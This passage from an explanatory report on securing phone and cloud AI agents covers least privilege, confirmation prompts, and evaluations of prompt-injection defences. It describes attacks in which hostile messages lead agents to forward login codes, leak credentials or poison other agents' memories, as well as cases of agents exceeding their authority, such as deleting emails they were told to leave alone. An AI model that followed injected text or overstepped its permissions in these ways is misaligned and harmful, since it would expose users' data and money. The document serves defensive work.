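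Terms of service add another risk. Many AI companies forbid users to bypass safeguards or reverse-engineer a service, and they can close a researcher's account without going to court, which can end a project as effectively as a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues therefore asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research.

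HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, published a standard safe-harbour text for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so a phone maker can permit tests of its agent but can't give permission for the model provider or WeChat, and a realistic test may involve all three. Researchers should check each company's terms before they start, and avoid other people's data even if a promise seems to cover it.

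### A flaw found in China in a phone sold in the EU

Suppose a researcher in Shenzhen finds that a stranger's message can make a phone's preinstalled agent reveal the user's home address. The phone's maker is a Chinese company that sells it in Germany. The company has no office in the EU, but it has an authorised representative in Germany. The agent uses a model licensed from another Chinese company.

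| Date | What happens | Who must tell whom |
|---|---|---|
| December 7, 2026 | The researcher reports the flaw to the phone maker | The phone maker must tell the model provider immediately if the flaw is in the model |
| December 9 | The two-day limit ends | The phone maker must have reported to the Chinese ministry |
| January 12, 2027, 15:00 | After a complaint, the phone maker is reasonably certain that thieves are using the flaw in Germany | The phone maker must inform affected users |
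| January 13, 15:00 | The 24-hour limit ends | The phone maker must have sent an early warning to Germany's response team and ENISA |
| January 15, 15:00 | The 72-hour limit ends | The phone maker must have sent them the fuller notification |
| January 20 | The phone maker releases a fix | The researcher may now publish, along with the remedy but without an attack tool |
| February 3 | The 14-day limit ends | The phone maker must have sent its final report |

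The Chinese ministry learns of the flaw five weeks before any EU authority does. If the thieves had never appeared, the phone maker would have had no duty to tell an EU authority. Selling the phone in the UK as well would not change this, because the British rule covers contact with people who report flaws, not with the government.

If the phone maker had released no fix, a customary 90-day deadline would have expired on March 7. A researcher in Berlin could then have published the details, subject to German law, but the researcher in Shenzhen would still have needed to go through the vendor and the Chinese authorities. The Berlin researcher's report would have reached the ministry too, because the two-day duty applies to the phone maker wherever the reporter lives.

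## Least privilege: limiting what an agent can reach

A phone maker can limit what its agent is able to do when the model behind it follows a stranger's instructions. This matters because the maker can't guarantee that the model will ignore them. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the underlying principle, which they called least privilege, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors.

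Accidents are still a good reason to limit an agent's access, even when there is no attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which of her emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agent started deleting emails anyway, apparently because her instruction dropped out when it condensed a large inbox to fit the model's working memory. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. If the agent had only had permission to read her mail, it could not have deleted any of it, even after losing the instruction.

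The same article reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of several thousand test runs.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how a user exploited a compiler's privileges at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler, which translated source code into a form the computer could run, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and when one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

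The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. A phone agent can be misused in the same way. A stranger who can't open the messages of the phone's owner can get the agent, which can open them, to forward a login code.

Hardy's remedy was to attach the necessary permission to each request. The user would give the compiler permission to write to a particular file, and the compiler would use that permission for the debugging output and its own for the statistics. This is hard to copy in an agent, because nothing reliably records whether the user's request or a stranger's message led to a given tap. Letting the compiler write only to the one file it needed in the directory, instead of to all of them, would have been simpler and would also have saved the billing records.

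### What Doubao's permissions allow

An agent that works by reading the screen nearly always sees more than its task requires. Zou and colleagues give the example of an agent that may see incoming message notifications while booking a ticket. They conclude that screen-reading agents inherently violate least privilege. Running one app on a virtual display reduces the exposure, but the agent still sees everything the app shows, including old orders, saved addresses and advertisements.

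Their analysis of Doubao lists the permissions of its three main components:

| Component | What its permissions cover |
|---|---|
| AI Kernel | Drawing over other apps; reading shared storage |
| Assistant | Recording sound; reading protected system settings; listing every installed app |
| AutoAction | Capturing the screen, including secure video output; injecting taps and typing; seeing, reordering and closing running apps |

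AutoAction can look at one app and act in another, which are the powers that matter most to an attacker. The list is an upper limit on what Doubao does, since it includes capturing secure screens, which the agent could not do in the trials. Zou and colleagues stress that they chose Doubao for its strong abilities and deep integration with the phone, "not because it is uniquely insecure". Other agents that tap and type in any app would need comparable access.

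Two of their trials show what this access allows. In one, the user asked Doubao to check a recent email. The agent tapped a link in it, and when the link failed to open in the mail app, the agent copied the address and opened it in the browser. Checking an email does not require a browser, so limiting the agent to the mail app would have stopped it when the link failed. In the other, the user asked Doubao to forward a message that had just arrived, and the agent did so without comment, although the message contained a verification code.

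### Ways to narrow an agent's access

The simplest limit is a list of apps that the agent may or may not operate. Zou and colleagues saw Doubao reduce the set of apps it would operate, excluding banking and messaging apps among others. Such exclusions remove the most valuable targets, but the user loses some of the most useful tasks. A list of forbidden apps also permits any sensitive app that nobody thought to include. Saltzer and Schroeder advised basing access on permission rather than exclusion, and Google's list of apps that Gemini may operate follows their advice. Neither kind of list restricts what the agent does inside an app.

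An app can offer the agent narrow functions in place of its screen. For example, a function for repeating a past order takes the order's number and returns a price. An agent using this function doesn't read the screen, so a hostile restaurant review can't show it a fake button. Android is starting to support such functions. They protect the user only if the agent has no other way to do the same thing.

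Restricting one tool does little if an agent can do the same thing through another. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, coding agents that write and run programs on a developer's computer. The experiments found that access checks are built into individual tools, so when the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through the command line instead. A phone agent with a safe ordering function and unrestricted control of the screen would have the same weakness.

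Permissions can also expire. If an agent gets access to a pizza app for one order and then loses it, an attacker has only those few minutes to misuse it. Expiry matters more when agents start other agents to do part of the work. Li and colleagues found that these sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions, so a sub-agent that only has to look up opening hours may be able to do everything its parent can.

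Limiting where an agent can send data addresses a different part of the attack. According to Zou and colleagues, an agent given the harmless task of summarising something can still reach any web address, and nothing stops it from typing personal details into a malicious form. A vendor could restrict the agent to the addresses its task needs. Salesforce's experience suggests that the limit has to cover every way the agent can send data out, since attackers who could no longer use links had the agent send an email.

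The remaining option is to give the agent its own login. Most phone agents use the user's logins. With a separate login, the mail service could let the agent read mail but not delete it, and the user could cancel the agent's login without losing access to the account. The service could also record which actions were the agent's. The service has to cooperate for this to work, whereas the phone maker can impose a list of apps without the service's help.

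Google's security team adopted the general idea in 2025. In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, Díaz, Kern and Olive set out three principles: an agent should have clearly defined human controllers, its powers should be limited to its purpose, and people should be able to observe its actions and plans. They consider fixed permissions too rigid for agents and want the limits to adapt to the task. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, extends least privilege to "least agency" in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025). Least agency restricts how much an agent decides for itself as well as what it can reach, and OWASP asks developers to avoid autonomy that the task doesn't need.

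### Enforcing the limits outside the model

Yue told the agent to wait, but that limit existed only as text for the model to read. Rules written in a prompt meet none of the three criteria that Li and colleagues use to judge them. Security engineers have long applied these criteria to access checks. A program must be unable to bypass the check or tamper with it, and people must be able to verify that it works.

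They also compared agents with operating systems, which acquired their protections over about five decades. Of 116 textbook mechanisms, only 11 carry over to agents intact and 65 are missing, most of them protections such as separate privilege levels and limits on resource use. The count depends on how you divide up an operating system, and the comparison concerns coding agents rather than phones. Still, experiments on 25 of the mechanisms support it reasonably well. They led to only two being reclassified, both from missing to partly present.

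Progent, a system that Tianneng Shi and colleagues presented in 2025, enforces the limits in ordinary code. It checks each of an agent's tool calls against a policy before letting the call through. A policy can forbid a tool entirely or allow it only with certain inputs. For example, it can allow bank transfers only to payees on the user's list. If a call breaks the policy, Progent blocks it and tells the agent, which can then try another way to do the task. Because the model doesn't decide which calls are allowed, hostile text that fools it completely still can't get a forbidden call through.

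The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks that contain hostile text meant to divert the agent. Without a defence, about 40% of the attacks succeeded. The revised version of their paper reports that none succeeded with Progent and that the agents remained about as useful and fast as before.

That is an excellent result, but the setting was favourable. AgentDojo's agents call named functions with readable inputs, so a policy can refer to a payee or an amount. A tap at a point on the screen doesn't specify a payee, so something would first have to work out what the tap means. The researchers also knew the tasks in advance and could write policies to suit them. Even with zero successes on the benchmark, a harmful action could still fit within a policy. For example, a policy that allows transfers to the landlord also allows them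 at the wrong time.

### Ordering the usual pizza

Suppose a user tells an agent to "order my usual pizza", and the agent is hijacked by hostile text it reads while placing the order. The table compares an agent that has broad access to the phone with one that has only the access this order needs. The limits are invented for this example, and code outside the model enforces them.

| Permission | Broad access | What a hijacked agent could do | Narrow access | What a hijacked agent could do |
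|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | Any app | Open the user's bank or email | The pizza app | Nothing outside the pizza app |
| Reading | The whole screen | Read messages and login codes | Past pizza orders and current prices | Learn what the user eats |
| Acting | Tap and type anywhere | Message contacts, change settings | Repeat one past order | Choose the wrong pizza |
| Paying | Any saved card | Buy gift cards for the attacker | One payment of up to €25 | Waste up to €25 |
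| Delivery | Any address | Send goods to the attacker | The user's home | Nothing |
| Sending data | Any website or contact | Send out whatever it has read | The pizza company, with no free text | Almost nothing |
| Duration | Until the user withdraws access | Repeat the attack next week | One order or 15 minutes | Nothing afterwards |

Under narrow access, the worst an attacker can do is make the agent order a pizza the user didn't want. Free text is banned because a note to the driver could carry data out if the attacker runs the restaurant or has ordered in its name. Delivery addresses are limited because an attacker who could choose any address could spend €25 of the user's money on food for themselves.

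The narrow agent is also less helpful. If the usual pizzeria is closed, it has to ask the user for more access before it can try another one or message the user's flatmate to ask what she wants. OWASP's principle of least agency suggests also limiting the model's choices. Repeating an old order is a fixed procedure, so the model doesn't need to choose any actions once software has interpreted the request.

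Most real permissions fall between the two columns. For instance, a session on Android's virtual display could limit the agent to the pizza app, but the agent would still see every page in that app and could tap every button.

### The Amazon Bedrock AgentCore case

On October 8, 2026, Zenity published an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud platform for running AI agents. Each agent runs in its own small virtual machine, which should keep a hijacked agent from reaching other agents. But each agent also has a role, Amazon's term for a set of permissions that a program uses through temporary credentials. If the customer didn't write a role, the agent got Amazon's default one.

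*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) draws on Zenity's report to explain what went wrong. The researchers built a simple agent that could make web requests. In an ordinary chat, they got it to fetch its own temporary credentials and send them to a server they controlled. The credentials also worked outside the platform, so the researchers no longer needed the agent.

The default role gave the researchers access to all AgentCore resources in the same customer account and region. They could list the other agents, download their source code, call internal agents not meant for the public, read private conversations, and retrieve stored keys to connected services. A role limited to the one agent would have confined the damage to that agent.

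The most persistent damage was to the agents' memories. The researchers added entries that made other agents fetch and follow instructions from an address the attacker controlled before every answer. Stolen credentials of this kind expire within hours, but false memories remain, and the company's staff would keep talking to an agent they trusted.

Zenity reported the access to credentials on December 25, 2025, and the broad role on January 12, 2026. In February, Amazon made the credentials harder to fetch on newly deployed agents and told Zenity that it was working on the cause. Amazon closed the first report in April as "informative". The role was unchanged when Zenity checked on June 22. By September 29, the role no longer let an agent call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve secrets stored in Amazon's secrets service. Amazon took between 161 and 260 days after the second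 report to narrow the role. Zenity waited 269 days before publishing, about three times the customary 90.

Amazon disputes that this was a vulnerability. A spokesperson called the findings "expected and documented behavior". This is partly fair, because the credentials worked as designed and customers could always write a narrower role. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had earlier found a similar account-wide role in AgentCore's starter toolkit, and Amazon responded by warning that default roles were meant for development and testing.

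But a warning doesn't change what the default role allows, and documenting the behaviour doesn't explain why any agent would need to read other agents' private conversations. Amazon's change is the best evidence that the role was broader than necessary, because it removed those permissions and no one has reported that this broke customers' agents.

The case also shows that a safeguard against one kind of confused deputy may not help against another. Trend Micro's *Cross-Service Confused Deputy Prevention for AgentCore* recommends a condition that lets the platform use a role only on behalf of the customer's own account and resources. This blocks attempts to use the role from outside. Zenity's attack started from an agent that already had the role legitimately, and every target was in the same account, so the condition would not have stopped it.

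### Agents whose needs nobody can list

The main objection to least privilege is that people want general-purpose agents. Someone who asks for help planning a weekend in Lisbon can't say beforehand which apps the agent will need. It may need the calendar, old emails, a map, two booking sites and a way to message a friend, and it may not discover that it needs to send the message until halfway through. Any missing permission can make the task fail, and a vendor whose agent keeps failing will be tempted to grant it access to everything.

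An agent can handle many kinds of tasks over a year without needing access for all of them at once. It may plan a trip on Monday and order a pizza on Tuesday, but it doesn't need the flight bookings while it orders the pizza. In such cases, temporary permissions barely reduce how useful the agent is, provided that something can work out which permissions each task needs.

Progent uses a language model to write a policy for each user request, and the policy can change as the task proceeds. The first policy is fairly safe from attackers because the model writes it before reading anything from them. Later changes are riskier because the request for more access may come from a web page. The model can also grant too much access from the start, and since most users would never inspect the policy, code would then enforce the wrong limits.

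It also helps to set separate permissions for reading and acting. Planning a weekend requires reading many sources that are hard to predict, but only a few bookings, payments and messages, mostly towards the end. An agent could have broad access for reading, no way to send anything out, and a separate permission for each booking. This protects the user's money better than their privacy, because searching a booking site also sends data. It also interrupts the user, who may approve requests without reading them.

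The objection is therefore strongest for open-ended tasks that mix private data with outside services. It does little to justify broad access for agents with one known job. AgentCore's customers, for example, could have listed in a few lines the access a customer-service agent needs.

For some tasks, an agent can leak sensitive information even if it has only the permissions it needs. When the user asked Doubao to forward the latest message, the agent needed permission to read that message and send it to another person, and it used those permissions to pass on the verification code.

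## Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions

Doubao had permission to forward the verification code, but the phone's owner would probably have objected if they had seen the message first. A confirmation step lets the user object before the agent acts. The agent prepares a sensitive action, stops, and goes ahead only if the user approves.

### Deciding when to ask

Payments, deletions and messages to other people are obvious points for an agent to stop and ask the user. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used four categories that ordinary users can recognise: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Zou and colleagues give a more technical list in Aura, their design for a phone operating system built around agents. The list covers the Android functions for payments,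 premium SMS, contacts, location and call logs, as well as installing apps, changing settings and sending data to outside servers. Aura suspends any agent that calls one of these functions until the call has passed further checks, which may include asking the user.

Either the model or ordinary code can apply such a list. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes tests in which OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, whose makers had given them a policy on sensitive actions, stopped to ask before steps such as creating an account or accepting terms of service. Among the general-purpose models, which ran in a separate browser tool without such a policy, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 noticed a ticked box for sharing the user's information and left it ticked.

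A confirmation policy fails when the model applying it misreads the situation. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent typically asks for confirmation only if its model recognises from the screen that the action is sensitive. A hostile app that can alter the screen can make a transfer look like a routine step, so the agent doesn't ask. None of their seven attacks tested this directly, but a model that can be misled by a false notice about a network delay could well be misled by one about a payment.

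Their remedy is to require confirmation based on what the action does. Code outside the model would check whether the agent is about to pay, delete or send something, regardless of how the model interprets the screen. As with Progent's policies, this is easier for named functions than for taps, because the code may have to rely on the same manipulated screen to determine what a button does. The app that owns the button doesn't have this problem, so it can require a fingerprint before a payment. A phone maker could also require approval for every tap in a banking app, but many of those requests would be needless.

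Even named functions need to be sorted into sensitive and harmless ones. Yan had a language model sort them using their descriptions. When a rule forbade a whole category, it let through 14% of the functions that belonged in it and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan did not test deliberately misleading descriptions, which would presumably fool the model more often.

Code can also ask for confirmation based on where the data came from. In Aura, a value taken from untrusted content can't go into a sensitive action until the user approves it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports a test of this approach on agents whose actions already had to satisfy fixed rules. Asking about the most severe actions added no protection, because the rules had already blocked them. Asking about actions that involved untrusted data cut the attack success rate from 23.1% to 8.7% for one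 class of attack, with an average of 0.57 questions per ordinary task. Users could face more questions on a phone, where much of what an agent handles comes from other people's messages and other apps' screens.

### A vague and a precise request

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Anna back €42 for a concert ticket. The agent looks for her account number but finds an attacker's account number in a hostile message. The table shows two ways to ask the user to confirm this payment.

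| | Vague request | Precise request |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "The assistant needs your permission to continue with the payment." | "Pay €42.00 to the account ending in 7731. You have never paid this account. The number comes from a message you received today at 14:02." |
| Original task | Not shown | "Pay Anna back for the concert ticket" |
| Buttons | OK / Cancel | Pay €42.00 / Don't pay |
| What a "yes" covers | Unclear, perhaps every payment in this session | This amount to this account, once |
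| No answer | The request stays open | The request expires after two minutes and no money moves |

The name and amount match what the user expects, so only the account and its origin could reveal the fraud. The warning that the account is new can come from the bank's payment records, so the model doesn't have to detect this.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such details help. In their main example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A hostile note gets the agent to put the raw invoice rows in the attachment. The recipient and file name look fine, so a confirmation request that shows only the next step gives the user no reason to refuse.

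Eighty volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction like this one. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request:

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
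| The same facts, with a sentence on the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly seems to help, though it doubled the time per decision and people found the work more demanding. The benefit of the final sentence is less certain. After adjustment, adding that sentence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The sentences were also designed to be correct. In a separate test, the software that would have to detect such violations found 89.2% of them, so some dangerous requests would come with a reassuring summary.

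Real confirmation requests are often vague. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the request showed a command without its effect on the files, and in 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. Showing more text alone is unlikely to solve this. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skip or give up on reading an agent's displayed reasoning because there is too much of it.

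### Binding approval to the action

Confirmation protects the user only if the agent then does what the user approved. In SafeBreach's attack on Gemini, a user who agreed to an innocent question could approve a hidden command. To prevent this, Hossain and colleagues show the user details taken from the action the agent is about to execute, not from the agent's description of it, and ask again if those details change after the user has seen them. For Anna's ticket, just before paying, code would compare the account and the amount with those the user approved. If either had changed, the agent would have to ask again.

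An unanswered request should count as a refusal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way to handle this in a coding agent. An automated reviewer checks the agent's actions, and after the reviewer has blocked three in a row or 20 in total, the agent asks the user. If the agent is running where no user can answer, it stops.

Phone agents will often get no answer to a confirmation request, because they work while the user is doing something else. While it waits, an agent can leave a message as a draft or food in the cart without doing much harm. If the user answers an hour later, the price may have changed, so the agent should prepare a new request instead of acting on the old one.

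### Displays that other apps cannot draw over

Even a precise confirmation request fails if a hostile app covers the account number with a different one, or if an agent that can simulate touches presses "Pay" itself. A trusted display prevents both by showing the request through protected hardware that ordinary software can't draw over or operate.

Android has supported such a display since version 9, on phones with the necessary hardware. Android's *Protected Confirmation* says the display can establish with high confidence that the user approved a message, even if an attacker controls the operating system. Android's guide for phone makers, *Protected confirmation implementation*, requires the dialog to accept only input the user produces while the dialog is open, which rules out an agent's simulated taps.

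The feature also ties the user's approval to a specific action. An app signs the text the user saw and any extra data, then sends it to the company that will carry out the transaction. According to Android's developer guide, that company then checks the signature. A bank could therefore refuse a payment that didn't match the text on the trusted display, such as one the agent changed after the user approved it.

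An agent installed as an app can ask for this display on a supported phone, but its developer can't count on it. Android's *ConfirmationPrompt* reference warns that the feature needs dedicated hardware and may be unavailable. A change to Android's code marked the feature as deprecated, which tells developers to stop relying on it. *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a copy of that change kept by OmniROM, a project that builds its own version of Android, cites high costs for phone makers and little use by app developers. OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* undoes the change, calling it an "inadvertent partial deprecation". The feature's future is unclear, and the costs of maintaining it remain.

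Protected Confirmation doesn't help an agent tell whether a dialog on its own screen is genuine. Frameworks that run on a computer can also ask the user to confirm on the computer's screen, which a phone app can't draw over unless it has taken control of the computer.

### What approval rates reveal

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. Neither figure shows how often users make mistakes, because most requests are legitimate and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

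Suppose a careful user and an inattentive user each receive 10,000 confirmation requests in a year, about 27 a day, and 10 of each user's requests are bad. Both refuse 3% of the legitimate requests, perhaps because they changed their minds. The careful user refuses nine of the bad requests, and the inattentive user refuses one.

| | Careful user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests approved, out of 9,990 | 9,690 | 9,690 |
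| Bad requests approved, out of 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Overall approval rate | 96.9% | 97.0% |

The inattentive user approves nine times as many bad requests as the attentive one, but their overall approval rates are almost identical. A bad request arrives about once every five weeks, after roughly a thousand harmless ones, so a user might understandably stop reading the requests.

To measure how often users approve actions by mistake, someone has to plant bad requests and count the approvals. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one confirmation prompt in each coding session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

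These results are worrying, but they probably exaggerate the problem for phones. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas people guarding their own money might read more carefully. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts may also have been the quicker, less careful testers. Anthropic also used the results to justify making its automated reviewer the default.

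Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the vaguest description. One likely reason is that half of the requests they saw were unsafe, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. The two studies also used different tasks, so the difference in results can't be attributed only to how rare unsafe requests were.

### How people supervise agents

Yan had people who don't work in software supervise an AI agent's 18 actions over a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these extra actions. Some of the extra actions may have been welcome, since 30 of the 34 people in this group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

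Users seem to pay more attention when an agent asks only occasionally, at important moments. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 22 people watched recordings of Operator using websites with manipulative designs and did similar tasks themselves. When Operator explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, the participants almost always checked what it had done.

The paper reports that supervising an agent helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but its table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four where everyone already avoided the manipulation, and a worse result in two. For boxes ticked in advance, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. But people often avoided the manipulation by abandoning the task when the agent did something unexpected, and several looked only at the item it had selected.

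People are also poor judges of how well they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes its automatic tests didn't catch. The participants left 43 of 71 such mistakes unfixed, and in 79% of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing an obvious failure apparently makes people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

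*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting test cases and giving reviewers a break or retraining when they miss one. An employer could do this. A phone maker could plant a false payment request, but it couldn't realistically require customers who approve it to retrain.

### Alternatives to asking every time

Users can pay more attention to each confirmation request when an agent asks less often. In the model from *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, remaining harm rises from 0.11 to 0.39 on a ten-point scale when reviewers are tired and attackers flood them with requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had reduced the prompts themselves by writing a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules effectively allow any command.

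Yan's results were discouraging for standing rules that users write beforehand in plain language. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four categories, and picked "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 that got through. Perhaps they felt their rules had already protected them, though the study can't establish the reason. Writing the rules also took time, so the total time saved was small and uncertain.

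Users can also approve a whole plan before the agent starts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends this alongside confirmation of individual steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one because it is clumsy rather than because they spotted an attack. A plan also can't include information the agent hasn't found yet, so someone who approved "find Anna's account number and pay her €42" would still lose the money if an attacker had planted a false account number.

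*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that offered little transparency or control. Users can tire of frequent prompts, a problem that automated review avoids.

Anthropic's reviewer is a second model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the outside text the agent has read, so neither can persuade it to approve an action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real use and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one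 the user had agreed to.

Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, also ran 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models with the reviewer switched on, and none succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without the reviewer, so this result is weak evidence that the reviewer helps. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves. The design would also need changes for a phone agent that taps the screen, because the reviewer would have to see the screen and could be exposed to hostile text on it.

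Delays and undo let the agent act without asking the user to confirm. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* favours drafts, trial runs and recycle bins over permanent actions wherever possible. This works well for deleted photos but badly for a login code, which an attacker can use as soon as it arrives. Delaying the message by five minutes would help only if the user noticed it in time, which is unlikely if the agent still finishes the user's task.

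The vendor can also have the agent refuse some actions, as Doubao did with money transfers and email deletion in Zou and colleagues' trials. Users then have to do these things themselves, which makes the agent less useful but avoids a confirmation prompt they might answer carelessly. Similarly, the reviewer in Anthropic's automated mode is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so the user has to leave that mode or run the command personally.

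Outside tests can't show whether fixed code or the model's own judgement makes Doubao refuse. If the model decides, a manipulated screen could stop it from refusing, just as it could stop it from asking the user to confirm. A list of forbidden actions also covers only the dangers someone foresaw.

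## Keeping untrusted content from steering the agent

In most agents, the same model reads untrusted content and decides what to do next. A vendor can try to make that model better at ignoring hostile text, or split the agent so that the part that reads untrusted content doesn't choose the actions. The first approach takes less work and lets the agent attempt any task, but it can't guarantee that an attack will fail.

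### Warnings, training and filters

Developers usually try to make a model ignore hostile text by writing warnings into its prompt, training it on example attacks, or filtering its input. All three methods depend on a model recognising an attack.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored their attacks to each defence. For example, a program proposed a hostile text, scored the result and revised the text. The tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table shows some of the defences against prompt injection.

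| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which parts of the input to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out text that looks hostile | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks hostile | 71% |
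| MELON | Runs the model again on a harmless request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

As few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Testing a defence only against known attack texts therefore has the same problem Jin and colleagues found when testing phone agents.

The filters failed partly because many successful attacks looked like ordinary office notices, such as a company rule requiring one extra step. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate messages. This would be a serious problem on a phone, where messages from banks, employers and relatives often contain instructions.

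The tests favored the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and could see each filter's confidence scores when attacking it. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### Results on newer models

Newer models resist hostile text better, but some attacks still succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no hint of it. The success rate was about 3% overall, and ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least.

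These rates can't be compared with the 90% in the earlier study, because Nasr and colleagues let an attacker keep refining a text against each case, whereas the contest's rates count every failed attempt. A rate of 0.5% still means one success per 200 attempts. Successes also came at a roughly constant pace throughout the contest, so participants apparently weren't running out of ideas. On the other hand, they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, information real attackers usually lack.

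The organisers repeated the contest five times between early 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and followed it with a bug bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use. People may still be better than most software at attacking agents. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier models trained to write attacks never succeeded against the strongest models, although OpenAI reportedly has an internal model that succeeds. A score of zero in an automated test may therefore mean only that the attacking software was weak.

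### Six ways to restrict the agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They suggest building agents that can do less. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees:

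1. Action selector: the model turns the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. A customer-service bot can fetch a link to the last order this way, but can't discuss what the order contains.
2. Plan then execute: the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. A hostile calendar entry can't add an email to the list, but it can change the text of an email that is already on it.
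3. Map-reduce: a separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can then get itself counted as an invoice but can't affect how the agent handles the other files.
4. Dual LLM: one model plans and acts but never reads untrusted text, and a second model reads the text but has no tools. The first model handles the second one's answers as sealed placeholders, which ordinary software fills in when an action runs.
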